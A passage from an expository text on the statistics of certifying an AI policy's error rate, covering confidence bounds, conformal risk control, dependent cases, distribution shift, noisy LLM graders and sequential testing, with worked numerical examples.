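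Dong and colleagues also used the calibration data to choose between the fixed budget and the learned rule, testing each at δ/2. This usually reduced the saving only slightly, but GPQA-Diamond had only 99 calibration questions. With so few, the exact test allows one lost question at δ = 0.05 and none at δ = 0.025. With Qwen3-32B, the average saving fell from the learned rule's 19.2% to 7.6%, because most of the thresholds that the learned rule would otherwise have used resulted in exactly one lost question.

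## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

An upper confidence bound guarantees only that it will fall below the true error rate R in at most a fraction δ of repeated draws of the held-out set. In the running example of 30 errors in 1,000 cases, the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.0405. At least 95% of the bounds computed this way from fresh samples would be at or above R.

### What 95% confidence does not mean

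The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular policy is safe. That probability also depends on how common good and bad policies were before the test. If a developer submits 100 policies whose error rates are all just above α, up to about 5 will pass on average (4.4 with the exact bound and 1,000 cases), and all of those certificates will be wrong. The guarantee still holds, because the procedure wrongly certifies at most 5% of bad policies on average.

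For the same reason, δ is not the share of certificates that are false. Suppose 10 of the 100 policies have an error rate of 3% and the other 90 have error rates just above 5%. About 9.4 good policies and 4 bad ones will pass, so roughly 30% of the certificates are false. Lowering δ to 0.0025 reduces that share to about 3%, because about 6.2 good policies and 0.2 bad ones pass.

R is also an average over cases, so a certificate gives no guarantee for any single case or subgroup. A policy with a 5% error rate could be wrong half the time on a group that makes up a tenth of all cases, if it makes no errors elsewhere. If 15 of the 30 errors occurred among 100 night-time images, the overall bound would still be 0.0405, but the exact bound for night-time images alone would be about 0.22. An evaluator interested in particular groups has to choose them in advance and compute a bound for each, dividing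 δ among them if all the bounds must hold simultaneously.

### A guarantee on the average

A different kind of guarantee limits the error rate averaged over draws of the held-out set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose a threshold for a policy whose loss can only fall as the threshold rises. They take the lowest threshold that satisfies

(total held-out loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

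where B is the largest possible loss. The added B stands for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet.

The argument starts with a hypothetical evaluator who can also see the next case and chooses the lowest threshold with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 cases. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The real evaluator assumes the next case has the largest possible loss and so never chooses a lower threshold, which keeps the expected loss at or below α.

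With 1,000 cases, a binary loss and α = 0.05, this rule accepts a threshold with up to 49 errors, while the exact bound allows 38. The chosen policy's error rate therefore tends to be close to 5%, and can exceed it for a large share of held-out sets. In one experiment, the method used 1,000 medical images to choose how many pixels to mark as possible tumour, with a 10% limit on the average share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the observed share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of the spread comes from measuring the share on only 781 other images.

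Guo and colleagues saw the same weakness when filtering false claims out of medical answers. They required the share of false claims to stay below its target in at least 80% of random splits, and a method that controls the average did not achieve this.

Controlling the average loss leaves less of the tolerance α unused than a high-probability bound does. The gap between α and the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n, and the user doesn't have to choose δ.

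The requirement that the loss can only fall matters more here than for a certificate on one frozen policy. Without it, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves only that the expected loss is at most α plus a term that depends on the number of thresholds. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, that term is 0.056, which alone exceeds a tolerance of 5%. It falls to 0.018 with 10,000 cases.

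### Independent cases

All the binomial calculations assume that each case is drawn independently. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from 100 users with ten cases each, and the policy gets all ten of a user's cases right or all ten wrong. Thirty errors then come from three users, so the evidence is equivalent to 3 errors in 100 independent cases, and the exact bound rises from 0.0405 to about 0.076.

An evaluator who overlooks this will certify any policy that fails on at most three of the 100 users. A policy with an error rate just above 5% will pass this test about 26% of the time, five times as often as δ allows. Bentkus's inequality allows dependence between cases only if the results of earlier cases don't change the expected loss on later ones. Here, if the policy errs on a user's first case, it is certain to err on that user's next nine.

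In practice, dependence is usually weaker. To account for it, survey statisticians often multiply the variance of an observed rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per user and ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same user. With ten cases per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance nearly doubles, and 1,000 cases give an estimate about as precise as 526 independent ones would.

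One remedy is to draw a single case at random from each user and apply the exact bound to those 100 cases. Another is to average each user's losses and treat the 100 averages as fractional losses. If the mean of these averages is 0.03, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is about 0.089. Both methods are valid no matter how a user's cases depend on one another, as long as the users are drawn independently. An evaluator who can still plan the data collection should prefer many users to many cases per user.

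Independence is easier to arrange in a simulator that resets before every episode, like the one GS and colleagues used. They tested twelve controllers, trained with four algorithms in three simulated environments, and ran 10,000 episodes for each controller in each condition. At a tolerance of 5%, two passed in the noise-free condition, with exact upper bounds of 1.04% and 3.28% on the failure rate. Most of the others failed by a wide margin. One controller missed its goal in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%.

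A third controller, trained to drive a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of its episodes. Its upper bound was 5.10%, slightly above the tolerance, because GS and colleagues divided δ = 0.1 among nine noise conditions. If they had planned to test only the noise-free condition, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. They trained each controller from a single random seed, so the certificates apply only to those controllers and don't show that the training algorithms reliably produce safe ones.

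### The same distribution

A certificate covers only cases from the distribution that supplied the held-out set, and the error rate can be much higher if that distribution changes. One of the two controllers that passed, which steered a simulated robot to a goal, failed in 2.87% of noise-free episodes. When GS and colleagues added random noise to its actions, scaled to 10% of their range, it failed in 2.96%. When they added the same amount of noise to its observations as well, it failed in 68.15%.

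A small shift in the distribution of cases can raise the error rate only slightly. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two. "The policy errs" is an event, so if the distance is ε, the error rate can rise by at most ε. In the running example, the bound of 0.0405 leaves room for a shift of only 0.0095 before the error rate could exceed 5%. If one case in 50 in actual use were of a new kind that the policy always got wrong, the bound on the error rate would be about 6%.

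An evaluator who expects a shift of at most ε can certify the policy at a tolerance of α − ε. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the exact bound at 4% allows at most 29 errors in 1,000 cases. The policy made 30, so it would fail. However, ε is usually unknown, and it is hard to estimate for complicated cases such as images or conversations.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also give a limit for shifted data, but theirs allows every held-out case to have its own distribution and adds up the distances between the new case and each of the n held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out cases and a distance of 0.001 for each, the sum is 1, which makes the limit useless for a loss between 0 and 1. When the held-out cases all share one distribution, the argument about a single event works after the threshold has been chosen and adds ε only once.

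If the evaluator knows how the mix of cases will change, they can correct for it by reweighting the held-out cases. If they know the possible conditions but not their frequencies, they can test the policy separately in each one, as GS and colleagues did. GS and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the set of conditions in which a controller passes. The only real check for unforeseen changes is to keep labelling a random sample of cases after deployment. At α = δ = 0.05, 59 recent cases without an error are enough for a new certificate.

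### Policies that change their own population

Sometimes the policy itself causes the shift. If a bank automatically approves loans for people whose predicted risk of default is low, applicants will learn to look less risky. A held-out set collected before deployment contains applicants who had no reason to do this.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, handle this by loosening the policy in small steps. They start with a threshold so strict that the policy makes no errors, for example because a person reviews every application. They then repeat the following steps:

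1. Deploy the current threshold and collect n new cases from the people who respond to it.
2. On these cases, compute the average loss that each lower threshold would have had.
3. Move to the lowest threshold for which

   average loss + confidence width + τ × (current threshold − new threshold) ≤ α

4. Stop when the threshold has moved by less than a minimum step set in advance.

The confidence width allows for sampling error, and Li and colleagues derive versions of it from Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's inequality, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and the normal approximation. Each round uses δ divided by the largest possible number of rounds. The last term on the left guards against people's reactions. Li and colleagues assume that moving the threshold changes the expected loss by at most γ times the size of the move, and that an upper limit on γ is known. The user sets τ at least as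 high as that limit.

Under these assumptions, and if the loss changes continuously with the threshold, every threshold deployed along the way has a risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The final risk is also within a chosen distance of α, so the policy does not remain needlessly strict.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated reactions. Applicants could lower their predicted probability of default by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get automatic approval, but their actual chance of defaulting stayed the same. An error was an automatic approval for someone who later fell seriously behind on payments. The tolerance was 0.3, δ was 0.1, and each round used 2,000 cases. They found that γ was at most 1.38 in this simulation. With τ set to 1.38, lowering the threshold by 0.1 in one step uses 0.138 of the tolerance, so the threshold has to be lowered slowly.

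The final risk stayed within the tolerance when τ was at least γ, and for some smaller values. In 1,000 runs with τ = 1, the risk stayed within the tolerance throughout. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

This is encouraging, but certifying a policy would usually be harder. Half the applicants in the sample defaulted, compared with about 7% in the original data, and a tolerance of 30% leaves plenty of room for both margins. The experiment also used the normal approximation, which has no guarantee at a fixed sample size. The biggest practical problem is that γ could be calculated in the simulation, but a real bank would have to guess how strongly applicants react. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails.

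When a policy learns from its own actions, the data shift as the policy changes. Prinster et al. and Guo et al. can correct for this part of the shift because they know how each policy chooses its actions. Both assume that the distribution of situations the policy faces stays the same, so their methods would not protect the bank from applicants who change their behaviour. Prinster et al. suggest recalibrating if the situations start to change, or accepting some excess risk.

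### Correct labels

The error count is accurate only if the grading is. Suppose the grader is another language model that misses 20% of the policy's errors and never marks a correct action as wrong. The recorded error rate then averages 0.8 times the true error rate R, so the evaluator has to divide any bound on the recorded rate by 0.8 to get a bound on R. With 30 recorded errors in 1,000 cases, this raises the Bentkus bound from 0.043 to 0.054, and the policy can no longer be certified at 5%. The exact bound rises from 0.0405 to 0.0506, which is also slightly above 5%.

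A larger held-out set does not fix this, because the grader misses the same share of errors in every sample. With enough cases, an evaluator who ignores the problem would almost certainly certify a policy whose true error rate is 6% but whose recorded rate is 4.8%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out the correction when the grader makes both kinds of mistake. Let TPR be the share of true errors that the grader flags, and FPR the share of correct actions that it flags by mistake. A true error rate of α then corresponds to a recorded rate of

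α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

For TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.01, a tolerance of 5% becomes 4.95% for the recorded rate, because the false alarms nearly cancel the missed errors. With 30 recorded errors, the policy would pass if the evaluator knew both rates exactly.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate them. Feng and colleagues use a small set of cases with human labels for this, and a large set that only the grader has labelled. They certify the policy if the recorded error rate on the large set is below

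α′ − z(δ) · √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ]

Here N is the size of the large set, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true errors and correct actions in the human-labelled set. The first term under the square root is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two account for uncertainty about the grader.

Those two terms can easily dominate when errors are rare. Suppose 10,000 cases have grader labels and 1,000 have human labels, and humans found 30 errors in those 1,000. With the same TPR and FPR as before, the recorded rate must be below about 4.1%. A policy with a true error rate of 3% passes about 92% of the time. The exact bound on the 1,000 human labels alone would certify it 94% of the time, so the 10,000 grader labels have not helped.

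Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the grader is worth using. These numbers don't meet it, but they would if the grader raised no false alarms. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, which used a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, a good grader clearly increased the chance of certifying an acceptable policy.

The paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that vanishes only as the sample size grows. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation behind it may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the variance by bounding the grader's two rates. This helps most when human labels are scarce, but it introduces a small bias, which is more acceptable in an estimate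 than in a certificate.

A cruder method gives a guarantee for every sample size. False alarms can only raise the recorded rate, so R is at most the recorded rate divided by TPR. The evaluator can compute an upper bound on the recorded rate and a lower bound on TPR, each with failure probability δ/2, and divide the first by the second. If the grader caught 24 of 30 errors that humans had found in a separate random sample, the exact lower bound on TPR is 0.614. With 30 recorded errors in 1,000 cases, the upper bound on R is 0.0426/0.614, or about 0.069. Most of the increase over 0.0426 comes from testing the grader on only 30 known errors.

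### One look at the data

The exact bound also assumes that the evaluator chose the number of cases in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) states more generally that monitoring the data and stopping when they look good invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Each extra look gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, and the evaluator stops the first time it passes, so later errors are never counted.

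At α = δ = 0.05, for example, the exact bound certifies a policy that makes no errors in 59 cases or five errors in 208. An evaluator who checks the bound after every case could certify the policy at either of these points or at several in between. If the policy's error rate is just above 5%, the chance that it is wrongly certified by the 208th case is about 12.6%, and this chance keeps growing as long as the evaluator continues.

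If a few looks are enough, the evaluator can plan them in advance and divide δ among them. With looks after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 cases, each at δ/4, the policy can pass with up to 4 errors at the first look or up to 34 at the last. A single test on 1,000 cases would allow 38, but with the planned looks a policy with a true error rate of 1% passes at the first look about 89% of the time, which saves 750 labels.

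To check the bound after every case, the evaluator needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, builds one from Hoeffding's inequality by allowing the nth bound to fail with probability at most 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ. The construction is easy to prove valid but very loose. After 1,000 cases its margin is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the simple Hoeffding bound.

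*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, by Arun Kuchibhotla and Qinqing Zheng, divides δ among stretches of sample sizes rather than among individual sample sizes. The largest sample size in each stretch is about 10% above the smallest. Within a stretch, they use a version of Bentkus's inequality that holds at all its sample sizes simultaneously, so the whole stretch needs only one share of δ. They call this stitching. For δ = 0.05, the stretch that contains n = 1,000 gets a share of about 0.00004, over a thousand times what the first method gives to n = 1,000 alone.

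Kuchibhotla and Zheng's tail bound depends on the variance of the losses, which the evaluator doesn't know, so they compute an upper limit on the variance from the same data. In their experiments, they reserve a third of δ for the chance that this limit is too low.

In 1,000 simulations at δ = 0.05, using binary data with a mean of 0.1 and up to 20,000 cases, the confidence sequence missed the true mean at some point in only 0.1% of runs. The method is therefore still conservative, partly because it reserves more than half of δ for sample sizes above 20,000. Even so, it was tighter than competing methods over most of the range. To estimate a mean to within 10% and then stop, it needed between 66% and 86% as many cases as the next best method.

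Even a good confidence sequence gives a looser bound than a method designed for a fixed sample size. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, reports 95% upper bounds of both kinds for the same data. The bound for a fixed sample size was 0.0664, and the bound valid at every stopping time was 0.1916. The paper still recommends the looser bound for a test collection that will grow, because a bound for a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if someone recomputes it whenever new cases arrive.

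An evaluator who only needs to decide whether R is at most α can use the betting test, which takes less work than a full confidence sequence and also allows stopping at any time. With α = δ = 0.05 and a constant stake of 0.42, a policy with a true error rate of 3% passes after a little over 600 cases on average, although individual runs vary widely. A fixed-size test with the exact bound needs about 630 cases for an 80% chance of certifying the same policy. The evaluator must choose the stake before the first case and count every case from then on, even if the early results are disappointing.
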